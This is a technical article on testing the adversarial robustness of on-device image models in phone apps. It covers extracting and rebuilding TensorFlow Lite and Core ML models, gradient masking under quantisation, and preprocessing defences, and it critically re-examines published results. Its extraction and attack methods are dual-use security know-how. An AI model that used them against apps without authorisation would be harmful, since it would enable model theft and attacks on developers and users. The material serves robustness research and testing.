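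PyTorch and TensorFlow compute gradients only for floating-point numbers, so they can't differentiate through a model's integer operations. Rounding a network's intermediate results also makes its output change in steps. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the true derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow.

The file may also lack some of the operators' settings, called attributes, such as the stride (the distance a filter moves between positions). Wu and colleagues treat these attributes as information that conversion removes, and recompute them from what remains.

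### Rebuilding the network

A .tflite file follows a published schema, so a parser can list its operators, the connections between them and the stored weights. ASTM, the tool that Wu and colleagues built, then works out missing attributes from the sizes of the data entering and leaving each operator. For a convolution,

stride = round((input size − filter size) / (output size − 1)).

Suppose a 3×3 filter turns a 224×224 image into a 112×112 map. Dividing (224 − 3) by (112 − 1) gives about 1.99, so the stride is 2. At that stride, the filter would fit into only 111 positions per row without padding, so the network must also pad the image.

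The next step turns the integer weights back into real values:

v = s(q − z),

where q is the stored integer, z is the integer that stands for zero, and s is the scale, the real value of one integer step. The file holds s and z alongside the weights. With s = 0.004 and z = 128, a stored weight of 203 becomes 0.004 × 75 = 0.30. The next integer, 204, stands for 0.304, so the weight before quantisation lay somewhere between about 0.298 and 0.302. The tester can't recover it more exactly and doesn't need to, because the shipped model also computes with 0.30.

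Operators that have no trainable counterpart need a replacement. For example, the phone turns a real value x into an 8-bit integer by dividing it by s, adding z, rounding, and clipping the result to between 0 and 255. REOM, Zhou and colleagues' tool, replaces this operator with separate ones for division, addition and clipping, and leaves out the rounding. This turns a step function into one with a usable gradient, but introduces a small error. For x = 0.301 and the same s and z, the phone gets 203 and the copy gets 203.25.

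Finally, the tool rebuilds the network in a framework that supports training and loads the recovered weights. ASTM generates Keras code. REOM converts the model to ONNX, a format for exchanging networks between frameworks, and then to PyTorch.

### How many models REOM converted

Zhou and colleagues collected 173,905 Android apps published on Google Play in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 674 contained TensorFlow Lite packages, and the team extracted 244 models from them. Existing tools converted 16 of the 244 to PyTorch, while REOM converted 226, or 92.6%.

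All 18 failures involved custom or deprecated operators. When REOM finds an unknown operator, it looks for a known one with a similar name and compares their effect on 100 random inputs. By default, it accepts the substitute if the outputs differ by at most 0.1 in L2 distance. Six of the 24 models with unknown operators passed. None would have passed at a limit of 0.001, and all 24 would have passed at 100, although the copies might have behaved quite differently from the originals. A conversion rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the error limit.

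The 92.6% also leaves out models the team couldn't extract. The team extracted no model file from most of the 674 apps, perhaps because some developers encrypted the model or had the app download it after installation. The result shows that an outsider could usually reconstruct an ordinary .tflite file from 2021 or 2022, but it doesn't give the share of all app models they could rebuild.

### How closely the copies matched

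Zhou and colleagues ran each copy and its original on 100 random inputs and divided the difference between their outputs by the output range. Most differences were below 0.001, which is about a quarter of a level for an output image with values from 0 to 255. Some models differed by up to 0.08, or about 20 levels, which would matter in a super-resolution test even before the attack began.

For models with floating-point outputs, the team didn't know the full range, so they used the range of the observed outputs. Dividing by too small a range makes a difference look larger, so this should overstate the differences, although the team warns that it may understate them.

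They also compared accuracy on real images for nine classifiers, including some from TensorFlow Hub, a public model library. The largest gap was 1.36 percentage points, for a cassava disease classifier whose accuracy fell from 93.12% to 91.76%. The gap was less than half a point for the other eight, and zero for three of those. Similar accuracy is limited evidence that two models behave alike, since each can get 93% of images right while making mistakes on different ones. Counting the images on which they give the same label would be a stricter check.

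Classifiers are also relatively easy to copy. The team traced differences of up to 0.05 to operators that resize data inside the network, because TensorFlow Lite supports interpolation methods that PyTorch lacks. Segmentation and super-resolution networks often rely on such operators, so the accuracy results for nine classifiers are weak evidence of how well REOM copies those networks.

A copy can closely match the shipped model's outputs and still give poor gradients, just as a staircase and a ramp can have nearly the same height everywhere but different slopes. The tester should therefore compute the adversarial image on the copy and then run it on the shipped model, as Zhou and colleagues did. Their copies produced far more successful attacks than substitute models did. If the shipped model fails on the image, the attack is confirmed even if the copy was imperfect. Otherwise, the tester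 needs further checks to tell whether the model is robust to the attack or the copy's gradients were poor.

### The code around the model

An exact copy of the network can still give wrong answers if the tester preprocesses the image differently from the app, so ASTM also recovers the surrounding code. Starting where the app calls the inference framework, it works backwards, collecting every statement that affects the model's input, until it reaches the raw image. It also works forwards from the call until the output has a form that a tester can score, such as a category and a confidence. It then translates the collected statements into Python and puts them in the right order. Across the 100 models Wu and colleagues studied, this code had a median length of 274 lines, and the median reconstruction took 17 seconds.

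In one of their examples, an object-detection app resizes pictures to 300×300 pixels before running the model. If the tester resizes them to 256×256 instead, the detections are wrong before any attack. Another app, for face segmentation, passes the colour channels to the model in a different order from most apps, and using the usual order also spoils its result. It also divides pixel values by 255, so a tester who missed this could apply a perturbation budget 255 times too large or too small.

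The app code that processes the model's output affects what counts as a failure. One photo app contains a segmentation model with 21 classes but displays only the pixels labelled as a person. An attack that changes a chair's label to sofa would lower the model's mIoU without changing anything the user sees.

ASTM can't directly handle packed apps, whose code is compressed or encrypted until they run, so the tester has to unpack them with other tools first. More seriously, Wu and colleagues required each rebuilt model to be perfectly equivalent to the shipped one but published no comparison of the two models' outputs. They judged the reconstructions by running the robustness test on them, which can't reveal a copying error because the predictions before and after the attack both come from the copy. Their finding that 56 of 100 models failed depends on this equivalence, which they didn't demonstrate.

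### Apple's Core ML

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,907 iPhone apps for *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* and found on-device models in 334 of them. Apple's Core ML was the most common framework, accounting for 638 of the 1,744 models whose framework they confirmed, while TensorFlow Lite accounted for 400. They treated Core ML models as grey-box, meaning that an outsider could read their structure but not their trained weights.

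To get around this, the researchers looked for the same model in the Android version of the app. They rebuilt the Android copy in trainable form, computed adversarial images on it and tried them on the iPhone model. The method works only when the developer has used the same network on both platforms. The team found only 62 models that had the same structure and weights in TensorFlow Lite on Android and Core ML on the iPhone. The two copies may also be different versions. In Merlin Bird ID, one of the apps they tested, the iPhone model's name ended in v18 and the Android model's in v17, so a tester should compare the two models' outputs before relying on such a pair.

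Later work casts doubt on the assumption that Core ML itself hides the weights. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 Core ML files and bundles from Apple's operating systems, many from firmware that anyone can download. By their criteria, 368 contained readable weights, and they recognised no encryption in any of the formats. Part of the count comes from a rough test of whether samples from a file look like ordinary floating-point numbers. Of the 281 weight files that passed, 43 did so only on samples in which every value was the same, which is weak evidence that they hold weights.

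These were Apple's own system models, for tasks such as filtering text messages and predicting battery charging. Third-party apps can use the same compiled format, but their developers may encrypt the models, so the census doesn't show how many third-party models are readable.

Apple's standard desktop tools can't open the compiled bundles, so the team recovered each network's program and weights, adjusted them to fit the public format, and checked that the new package loaded and made a prediction. This worked for 155 bundles (73 of 276 from a virtual test iPhone and 82 of 579 from firmware). Most of the others were in older formats that contained no program to convert, and 566 of these already ran in Apple's native runtime. The totals include copies of the same model from different platforms.

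Loading a model is enough for query-based attacks, but it doesn't provide gradients. Agyemang and colleagues tested robustness with changes chosen in advance, such as added noise or missing features, so their results aren't comparable with PGD results. They also assumed, without measuring, that the converted models agree with those on the phone. To run PGD, a tester would still have to translate the recovered program into a training framework and compare the outputs of the two versions.

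Eleven of the bundles let the phone retrain some of their layers, but retraining requires gradients for those layers' weights, not for the input pixels.

### Protecting the model file

Few developers appear to protect their models. Hu and colleagues traced 226 models from 62 iPhone apps to the apps' Android versions and found that developers had obfuscated, compressed or encrypted 24 of them there. Quantisation offers no protection of its own, since an 8-bit weight is as easy to read as a floating-point one once the scale is known. The main options each make a different part of reconstruction harder:

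| Protection | What becomes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the model file | Reading the weights from the installed app | Decryption when the model loads, and a key to manage |
| Splitting the model into several files | Working out how the parts fit together | Slower inference, because the app loads and parses more than one file |
| Obfuscating operator names | Reading the graph with standard tools | A modified runtime that uses more memory and time |
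| Using custom operators | Finding a trainable replacement | Extra code to write and maintain |

Zhou and colleagues suggest splitting and obfuscation as defences, but they describe the drawbacks without measuring them, so a developer can't tell from their work whether users would notice the delay.

None of these options keeps out a determined analyst who controls the phone. An encrypted model must be in usable form in memory while it runs. The analyst can also trace how the app assembles a split model, or study a custom operator's code by hand. Even when names are obfuscated, operator timings can reveal a model's architecture. A review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues describes an attack that inferred architectures this way on a mobile graphics processor with 97.2% accuracy, although it did not recover the weights. Developers can also run the model in a trusted execution environment, a part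 of the processor isolated from ordinary apps, but the review notes that researchers have repeatedly found ways around such isolation.

The review concludes that research on defences is lopsided. Half of the defence papers address the theft of models or other intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. No defence paper addresses adversarial attacks, as noted earlier. These proportions are based on a small number of papers. The review's introduction gives a total of 71 works, but its selection table lists 61, of which 17 are attack papers and only six of those concern adversarial attacks. The review also classifies each paper by its main contribution, so REOM counts as model theft even though its purpose is to enable adversarial attacks.

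The search terms probably widened the gap. To find defences, Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched for papers about on-device or edge AI that mentioned terms such as "obfuscation", "trusted execution" or "differential privacy", but they did not include "adversarial training" as a term. The review is good evidence that researchers have published little on adversarial defences specifically for phones, but developers can still apply general methods such as adversarial training before converting a model.

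### Why hiding the weights does not make a model robust

If a developer encrypts the four-pixel cat classifier from the first section, the classifier still misclassifies the altered image, and the attacker only has to find that image another way.

If the app displays the score, an attacker can recover the gradient of this four-pixel linear classifier in five runs. The first run uses the original picture, and each of the other four raises a different pixel by one level. If raising the first pixel moves the score from 1.0 to 1.08, that pixel's weight is 0.08, and the attacker finds the other weights in the same way. A deep network requires far more runs, but an attacker may not need any if the app's Android version contains a readable copy of the same network, or if the developer fine-tuned a public model.

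Protecting a model's weights can also distort a robustness test. Suppose PGD fools a classifier on 90% of images when the tester has the weights, but a transfer attack fools it on 20% when the developer has encrypted them. The 20% figure measures how well that transfer attack works without the weights, and a better substitute model could raise it. Encryption doesn't change which images fool the classifier. Developers can avoid this distortion by computing the attack on an unprotected build and then running the resulting images through the protected app, whose outputs should match the unprotected build's.

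## How quantisation and image processing change the result

Rounding can hide a network's weaknesses even from a tester who has recovered every weight, because it removes the gradient that PGD follows. In a phone app, rounding usually happens in two places. The image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, and a quantised network rounds its intermediate results. Resizing, cropping and compression also alter a perturbation before it reaches the network.

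### Why rounding stops PGD

A hypothetical model takes a single pixel x, from 0 to 255, as input. It computes h = 0.02x, rounds h to the nearest tenth, subtracts 1.85 to get a score, and outputs "cat" if the score is positive. At x = 100, h is 2.0 and the score is 0.15.

Every x between 97.5 and 102.5 gives the same rounded value, so the score stays constant there and its gradient is zero. At the two ends the score jumps and its gradient is undefined. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel at 100 however many iterations the tester allows. A random start would usually put it on another flat stretch. Lowering the pixel to 92 brings h to 1.84, which rounds to 1.8, and the score falls to −0.05. The tester would miss this and wrongly conclude that the model withstands the attack at ε = 8. This is gradient masking, in which a model looks more robust than it is because its gradients do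 not lead the attack to inputs that fool it.

The straight-through estimate restores a usable signal. The forward pass rounds as usual, so the loss is still that of the quantised model. The backward pass treats rounding as the identity, with a derivative of 1:

∂L/∂h ≈ ∂L/∂q,

where q is the rounded value of h. In the example, the estimated slope of the score is 0.02 per pixel level, so PGD lowers the pixel. With steps of 2 levels, the run looks like this:

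| Pixel x | h | Rounded value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 98 | 1.96 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 96 | 1.92 | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| 94 | 1.88 | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| 92 | 1.84 | 1.8 | −0.05 |

The first step doesn't change the score, but the attack continues and succeeds on the fourth step. The estimate works well here because the real score falls by 0.1 every 5 levels, an average of 0.02 per level.

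The straight-through estimator is less accurate in a deep network with many rounding operations. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) traces the method to Bengio, Léonard and Courville and notes that its theory remains limited. *StableQAT* (2026) warns of a substantial mismatch between the estimate and the rounding function in training. An attack can tolerate this mismatch better than training can, because the tester runs the final image through the real rounding. A bad estimate may cause the attack to miss an adversarial example, but it can't produce a false one.

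### Masking in very confident networks

Rounding is not the only cause of gradient masking in quantised networks. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied the extreme case of binary networks, whose weights can take only two values. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8, using a step size of 2 levels. The table gives the remaining accuracy:

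| Network | Plain PGD, one start | Plain PGD, 20 starts | Improved PGD, one start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

The improved attack multiplies the logits by a constant β before computing the loss, which doesn't change the model's answers. The gradient becomes

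β · (p(β) − y) · J,

where p(β) is the list of class probabilities after scaling, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and J contains the derivatives of the original logits with respect to the pixels. In an extremely confident network, p(β) − y rounds to zero, which is the vanishing gradient that AutoAttack's DLR loss avoids. A smaller β makes the network less confident, but a β close to zero shrinks the whole product. Gupta and Ajanthan therefore choose β either from the size of the derivatives in J or by searching for the value at which the gradient responds most strongly to changes in the image.

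PGD with the DLR loss also reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binary weights to zero. When the network's activations were binary too, its accuracy was 4.57% under this attack and 0.03% under the improved attack.

Two of the checks described earlier exposed the masking. Extra iterations didn't help plain PGD, and adversarial images computed on a full-precision network fooled the binary network more often than a direct attack did. Raising the budget did not expose it, which Gupta and Ajanthan attribute to the random start.

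In tests, ImageNet networks that kept the first and last layers in floating point and used additional scaling factors in each layer showed no gradient masking, and plain PGD broke them completely. 8-bit phone models also use scaling factors, so they may not have the severe masking seen in fully binary networks, but a tester still needs to check.

### Three different tests

Studies of quantised models use the word "attack" for experiments that establish different things:

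| Test | Source of the gradients | A success shows | A failure may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the float reconstruction, scored there | The reconstruction | The reconstruction is vulnerable | The integer model differs from the reconstruction |
| Direct attack on the integer model | Straight-through estimates | The integer model is vulnerable | The estimates are poor |
| Replay on the phone | A float model | The shipped model is vulnerable | The perturbation suited only the float model |

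Only the direct attack tailors its perturbation to the integer model. Testers often run this attack on a simulation that rounds values as the phone does but still allows a backward pass, so they should then test the resulting images on the phone.

*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested direct attacks on an 8-bit network separately from attacks computed on its full-precision version, although its networks classify brain signals (EEG) instead of images. The attacks used PGD with 20 steps and five restarts. Direct attacks left the main network, EEGNet, with 22.83% accuracy in full precision and 22.57% in simulated 8-bit form. Attacks computed on the full-precision network left the 8-bit version with 22.78%, so they were almost as strong as direct attacks. The 8-bit networks were then run on an edge computer, the Jetson Orin Nano, where their predictions on adversarial signals matched the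 simulation 97.84% of the time for EEGNet and 94.98% for a second network, ShallowConvNet. The simulation was therefore a good guide to the device's behaviour, although some layers on the device still ran in floating point.

Their results for pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, show how a replay can mislead. They measured transfer efficiency as

(clean accuracy − accuracy under transfer) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack).

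An efficiency of 1 means that the replayed attack did as much damage as the direct one. Attacks generated on the unpruned ShallowConvNet had an efficiency of 0.897 when replayed on a version with half its weights removed. A tester relying on replays would have called the pruned network more robust, but direct PGD reduced the two to almost the same accuracy, 42.12% with pruning and 42.39% without.

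### Does quantisation make a model more robust?

Eslami Abyane and Hemmati (2021), in *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, concluded that quantisation changes robustness. They compared TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile on an Android phone, using full-precision and quantised versions of MobileNetV2, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. They attacked each model with FGSM, the basic iterative method with ten iterations, and Boundary Attack, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original using only predicted labels. This gave 36 mobile configurations, each tested on 3,000 ImageNet images that all the PC models had classified correctly.

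Neither framework was consistently more robust, and moving an unquantised model from PC to phone usually made little difference. Quantisation lowered attack success in every case, by a median of 3.55 percentage points for FGSM, 2.43 for the iterative method and 23.77 for Boundary Attack.

However, these attacks replayed adversarial images that the researchers had computed on a PC, partly because the mobile frameworks offered no gradients. The results therefore show that attacks on the float model were less effective on the quantised one, but not that the quantised model was harder to attack directly. The large drop for Boundary Attack supports this reading. Boundary Attack looks for images just across the decision boundary, so a slight shift of that boundary can restore the correct label.

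Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, ran PGD directly on 8-bit versions of ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121, using ε = 8/255 and 20 steps of 1/255. The attack succeeded on 98.4% to 98.7% of 3,000 ImageNet images. Quantisation therefore gave these models no strong protection at that ε, but it might still help slightly at values too small for the attack to succeed on nearly every image. The paper cites earlier work that found quantised models more robust than their originals against small perturbations and less robust against large ones.

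Hao's team also showed that quantisation can create weaknesses that a test of the original model misses. The two versions differed in whether they got an image right on 6.3% to 8.1% of clean images, although their overall accuracy was similar. The team's attack, DIVA, widens this gap by maximising

p_original(y) − c · p_edge(y),

the difference between the probabilities that the original and edge models give the correct label, with c usually set to 1. DIVA fooled the edge model while leaving the original's answer correct on 92.3% to 97% of images. Ordinary PGD aimed at the edge model did so on 30.2% to 50.9%. A developer who checks suspicious images only on the original model would see nothing wrong with most DIVA images.

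Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, argue that earlier studies found quantised models robust because they used attacks poorly suited to such models. Their attacker sees only the predicted labels of an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier. It submits 50,000 images, trains a full-precision ResNet50 on the returned labels, computes adversarial images on that copy and submits them to the original classifier. At ε = 8/255 this lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, from 85.3% to 38.0%, while the best rival attack that used the model's confidence scores lowered it by 19.7 points. This is a transfer attack, although the team calls it white-box. The 38% is unlikely to be the model's true robust accuracy, because the copies agreed with their targets on only 82% to 84% of predictions.

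Much coarser quantisation may improve robustness for a different reason. In *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks*, Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023) trained a network whose weights take only three values. Under attack on CIFAR-10, it was on average 8.3% more accurate than a standard benchmark network for tiny devices. They attribute this to quantisation-aware training acting like Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large derivatives of the output with respect to the input.

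The proof shows that training computes derivatives layer by layer, but ordinary training does that too. Computing a derivative doesn't penalise its size, so the proof doesn't establish the claim. The networks being compared also differ in architecture as well as quantisation. Comparing the quantised network with its own full-precision version would isolate the effect of quantisation.

Gupta and Ajanthan compared full-precision and binary versions of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. Under the strongest attack they tried on each, the full-precision network kept 47.17% accuracy and three binary versions kept between 39.34% and 42.14%, so binary weights made these networks less robust.

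Even if low precision helps against small perturbations, it may not help against other changes to the image. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports mean success rates above 70% for conspicuous adversarial patches, even on 2-bit networks. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports a separate weakness that does not involve an attacker. Quantising one vision transformer to 4 bits lowered its accuracy on sketches by 4.02 points, a loss that did not show up on the standard test images.

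On current evidence, 8-bit quantisation is not a defence. The improvements reported for phones came from tests with replayed attacks. Direct attacks almost always succeed against 8-bit vision models, and in the EEG study they did as much damage with quantisation as without it.

### What happens to a perturbation before it reaches the network

PGD works with fractional pixel values, but an 8-bit image file stores only whole-number levels. A pixel value of 100 raised by 0.4 is saved as 100, and one raised by 1.3 is saved as 101. When ε is a whole number of levels, as with 8/255, rounding can't push a value outside the budget, but it can undo an attack that only just crossed the decision boundary. This happened to Boundary Attack in Eslami Abyane and Hemmati's experiment. The attack should succeed on every image by construction, but saving the results as PNG files restored the correct label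 on many of them.

Resizing can cancel an attack's changes to neighbouring pixels. If an app halves a picture by averaging each 2×2 block, changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 within a block cancel, while four changes of +8 survive in full. When an attack includes the resizing in its gradient calculation, all four pixels receive the same sign because they feed the same averaged value. An attack that ignores the resizing may use its perturbation budget on patterns that the averaging removes. If the app instead keeps one pixel from each block, only the changes to that pixel affect the result.

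Cropping discards part of the perturbation. A common procedure scales the shorter side of the image to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224 square. For a 4:3 photograph, this keeps about 57% of the picture, and changing the rest has no effect.

JPEG compression divides the image into 8×8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually with larger steps for the fine ones. With a step of 40, rounding removes a perturbation that raises a pattern's strength from 0 to 12, but enlarges one that raises it from 15 to 27, because 15 rounds to 0 and 27 rounds to 40.

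A sound attack starts from the full-size picture and runs every step of the app's image processing inside the PGD loop, using straight-through gradient estimates wherever the app rounds. If a step is random, or the tester doesn't know how strongly a messaging service will compress the picture, the attack can average its gradients over many possible versions. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) lists this technique, called expectation over transformation, among the ways around gradient masking. Finally, the tester should save the image, reload it and run it through the app's own code. Without these steps, a low success rate may only mean that the image processing disrupted an attack that didn't account for it.

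### Six preprocessing defences

Some developers use such processing as a deliberate defence. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested six versions: Gaussian blur, JPEG compression, median filtering, fewer bits per colour value, shrinking and re-enlarging the picture, and blur followed by JPEG. They used 500 images from Tiny ImageNet that all three of their networks classified correctly, and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The defences worked best at the smallest budget:

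| Network | Attack success at ε = 0.001 | Highest recovery rate | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.2% | 52.23% | 4 bits per colour value |
| MobileNetV2 | 90.8% | 25.99% | Blur, then JPEG |
| EfficientNetB0 | 100% | 0.6% | Blur or JPEG |

The recovery rates appear to be percentages of the successful attacks. For ResNet50, the rate of 52.23% matches 246 of the 471 images that FGSM had caused the model to misclassify. At larger perturbation budgets, recovery on MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%.

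FGSM takes only one step, and here it was not adapted to the defence. A stronger attack should leave even less recovery, so the poor recovery on MobileNetV2 is useful evidence against the defence. The 52% recovery on ResNet50 is much weaker evidence of protection, because an attacker could include the 4-bit rounding in PGD with a straight-through estimator. The paper treats its recovery rates as upper bounds.

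The stated perturbation budgets (ε) may also not match the actual pixel changes. The reported PSNR is 26.28 dB for both ResNet50 at ε = 0.05 and MobileNetV2 at ε = 0.1, so the same ε apparently meant about twice the pixel change on ResNet50. On the stated input scale of −1 to 1, ε = 0.001 is 0.13 of a pixel level, which rounding would erase, but the reported PSNR of 51.16 dB implies a typical change of 0.7 levels. Truncating pixel values instead of rounding them would explain this, because even the slightest decrease would then lower a value by a whole level. If the networks received those images, the real perturbation was larger than the stated budget.

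Mukta and colleagues attribute the almost complete failure on EfficientNetB0 to its architecture, but input scaling is a plausible alternative. The PSNR for that network is 4.56 dB at every budget, which corresponds to a typical difference of 151 levels out of 255, more than any permitted perturbation could cause. The researchers attribute this to the network's internal scaling and exclude its PSNR and SSIM from their comparisons, but keep its attack and recovery rates.

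All these figures could result from mistakenly clipping images with values from 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1, which turns nearly every pixel white. The attack would then appear to succeed at any perturbation budget ε, and no filter could restore the image. A run at ε = 0 would show whether this happened, because without this error every image should keep its correct label.

The transfer results also suggest a scaling problem. Images computed on MobileNetV2 fooled ResNet50 100% of the time at every perturbation budget, and vice versa. At ε = 0.001, the direct attacks succeeded only 94.2% and 90.8% of the time. A transfer attack that outperforms a direct one can indicate gradient masking, but feeding one network an image scaled for the other would produce the same result.

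The paper also proposes using the filters to detect attacks by rejecting an image if the network's output changes too much after filtering. The evidence for this comes mainly from EfficientNetB0, where filtering lowered accuracy on clean images by 24 points on average but rarely restored the correct label on attacked ones. If attacked outputs stay nearly unchanged, as the paper states, this rule would reject clean images and accept attacked ones.

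## Image classification

Testers score a classifier under attack in three common ways, and the results can differ by tens of percentage points on the same images. The three methods also differ in how they count the mistakes a model makes without an attack. This difference matters for phone models because they are often less accurate than the large networks that testers compare them with.

### Three scores on the same 100 images

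Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and a tester then attacks all 100:

| Before the attack | Correct label afterwards | Same wrong label | New wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 correct | 30 | – | 50 |
| 20 wrong | 0 | 12 | 8 |

In the formulas below, 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy counts the images that the model gets right both before and after the attack:

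R = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ] = 30/100 = 30%.

Success among correctly classified images leaves out the 20 that the model got wrong anyway:

S = Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] / Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] = 50/80 = 62.5%.

The change rate compares each answer with the model's own clean prediction, whether or not that was right:

C = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)] = 58/100 = 58%.

If A is the clean accuracy, then R = A(1 − S), which here is 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.30. C can't be calculated from A and S alone, because it also depends on the images that the model misclassified before the attack. C is useful because it needs no true labels, and models taken from apps rarely come with labelled test images. Wu and colleagues used C to score in-app classifiers.

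C also depends on which label the attack uses in its loss. An attack that pushes images away from their true labels is not designed to change an answer that is already wrong. If the loss uses the model's own prediction instead, the attack might change 15 of the 20 wrong answers rather than 8. C would then rise to 65%, while R and S could stay the same.

S can make a weak model look robust. A second classifier that gets 50 images right before the attack and 25 after it has an S of 50%, which looks better than the first classifier's 62.5%, but it gets fewer images right under attack than the first. A model that gives every picture the same label has an S and a C of zero. Both scores are therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

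### Untargeted and targeted goals

With k classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any of the k − 1 wrong labels, while a targeted attack must produce one specific wrong label. The two goals are the same when k = 2 and differ more as k grows. If an attack made every class equally likely to be predicted, the untargeted success rate would be 1 − 1/k and the targeted success rate would be 1/k. These rates are 90% and 10% for ten classes, and 99.9% and 0.1% for a thousand.

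Attacks can change a prediction to some wrong classes more easily than to others, because some are much closer to the correct class. Suppose a picture of a husky has logits of 9 for husky, 8 for malamute and −3 for teapot, and the budget lets an attack narrow any gap by 4. The attack can change the prediction to malamute but not to teapot. Adding classes tends to add close neighbours like the malamute, which helps an untargeted attack, and ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds. A targeted attack benefits from these neighbours only when one of them is the target, so its success rate depends heavily on whether the tester picks targets at random or picks the most or least likely wrong class.

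### Direct and transfer attacks on nine classifiers

Zhou and colleagues used their conversion tool, REOM, to compare direct attacks with transfer attacks on nine TensorFlow Lite classifiers. They took the classifiers from TensorFlow Hub and an earlier study of Android apps, choosing ones with large public datasets. They report using 848 test images for the fruit classifier and 10,000 for each of the others. They measured attack success only on images that the model had classified correctly.

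The direct attack computed adversarial images on the PyTorch copy and ran them on the original TensorFlow Lite model. The transfer attack used a similar public model, fine-tuned on training images for the task, as the substitute. Both attacks ran for 400 iterations at stated L2 budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. The step sizes were 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.04, respectively, so the steps could add up to at least four times the budget.

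These are the untargeted PGD success rates, with the direct attack first and the transfer attack second:

| Classifier | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 2.90% / 0% | 28.12% / 0.22% | 99.55% / 4.02% |
| Skin cancer | 1.91% / 0% | 20.58% / 0.31% | 100% / 3.02% |
| ImageNet | 89.03% / 4.56% | 96.14% / 5.62% | 99.65% / 10.23% |
| Sign language | 0.60% / 0% | 31.05% / 2.74% | 100% / 12.42% |
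| Plant | 72.31% / 2.64% | 80.40% / 19.59% | 99.92% / 41.40% |
| Cassava disease | 57.97% / 1.31% | 67.11% / 8.37% | 99.87% / 30.86% |
| Plant disease | 0.80% / 0% | 14.79% / 0.36% | 100% / 1.96% |
| Insect | 41.82% / 0.62% | 53.77% / 1.86% | 96.27% / 23.89% |
| Bird | 56.00% / 1.30% | 67.99% / 4.51% | 99.49% / 27.72% |

According to the paper's abstract, REOM raises attack success from 10.23% to 89.03% with perturbations a hundred times smaller. Both figures come from the ImageNet classifier alone, the first from the transfer attack at a budget of 1.0 and the second from the direct attack at 0.01. Mixing the budgets understates the direct attack's advantage on this model, because the transfer attack's success is only 4.56% at 0.01. On the sign language classifier, the same mixed comparison would show success falling from 12.42% to 0.60%. The direct attack at 0.01 beats the transfer attack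 at 1.0 on five of the nine models and loses on four.

The 2026 review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues repeats "89.03% vs 10.23%" but omits the budgets and that both figures are for a single model. Its table of attacks lists the result beside "244 TFLite models", the number Zhou's team collected for conversion, so a reader could mistake 89% for the average over all 244. The average over the nine models is 36% at the same budget as the 89% result.

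The comparison at equal budgets is more reliable. The direct attack did better on every model at every budget, for both untargeted and targeted goals. Zhou's team also ran the direct attack with the basic iterative method, and the results were always less than one point from PGD's. This agreement adds little independent evidence because the two algorithms are so similar.

Targeted attacks were much harder than untargeted ones at the smallest budget, where targeted direct PGD succeeded on 0.08% to 19.09% of images, depending on the model. Success against the ImageNet model, which has a thousand classes, fell from 89.03% for untargeted attacks to 3.97% for targeted ones. Success against the cassava model fell from 57.97% to 19.09%, and the standard cassava leaf dataset has only five classes. At a budget of 1.0, targeted success ranged from 71.89% to 99.88%.

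The success rate of targeted attacks on the fruit classifier fell from 2.90% at a budget of 0.01 to 1.61% at 0.1, then rose to 86.41% at 1.0. A larger budget can't make a complete search less successful, so the search at 0.1 most likely missed adversarial images that lay within its budget.

A copying error in the table is also possible. The 2.90% is identical to the untargeted figure and matches 13 of 448 images, whereas 1.61% and 86.41% match 7 and 375 of 434. No whole number of images out of 434 rounds to 2.90%. The untargeted fruit results also fit a total of 448 images but not the reported 848. Under either explanation, the fall involves only a few images.

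### How large were the perturbations?

The stated budgets are surprisingly small. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.01 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image changes each value by 0.0066 of an 8-bit level. If the attacked picture had to be an ordinary 8-bit image, this budget would allow a change of one level in only six values. It is hard to believe that such a small change would fool a classifier on 89% of images. Torchattacks, a common library of attacks, has a default L2 budget of 1.0 on the same scale, which is a hundred times as large. In a separate test with query-based attacks, Zhou's team used an L2 distance of 15.

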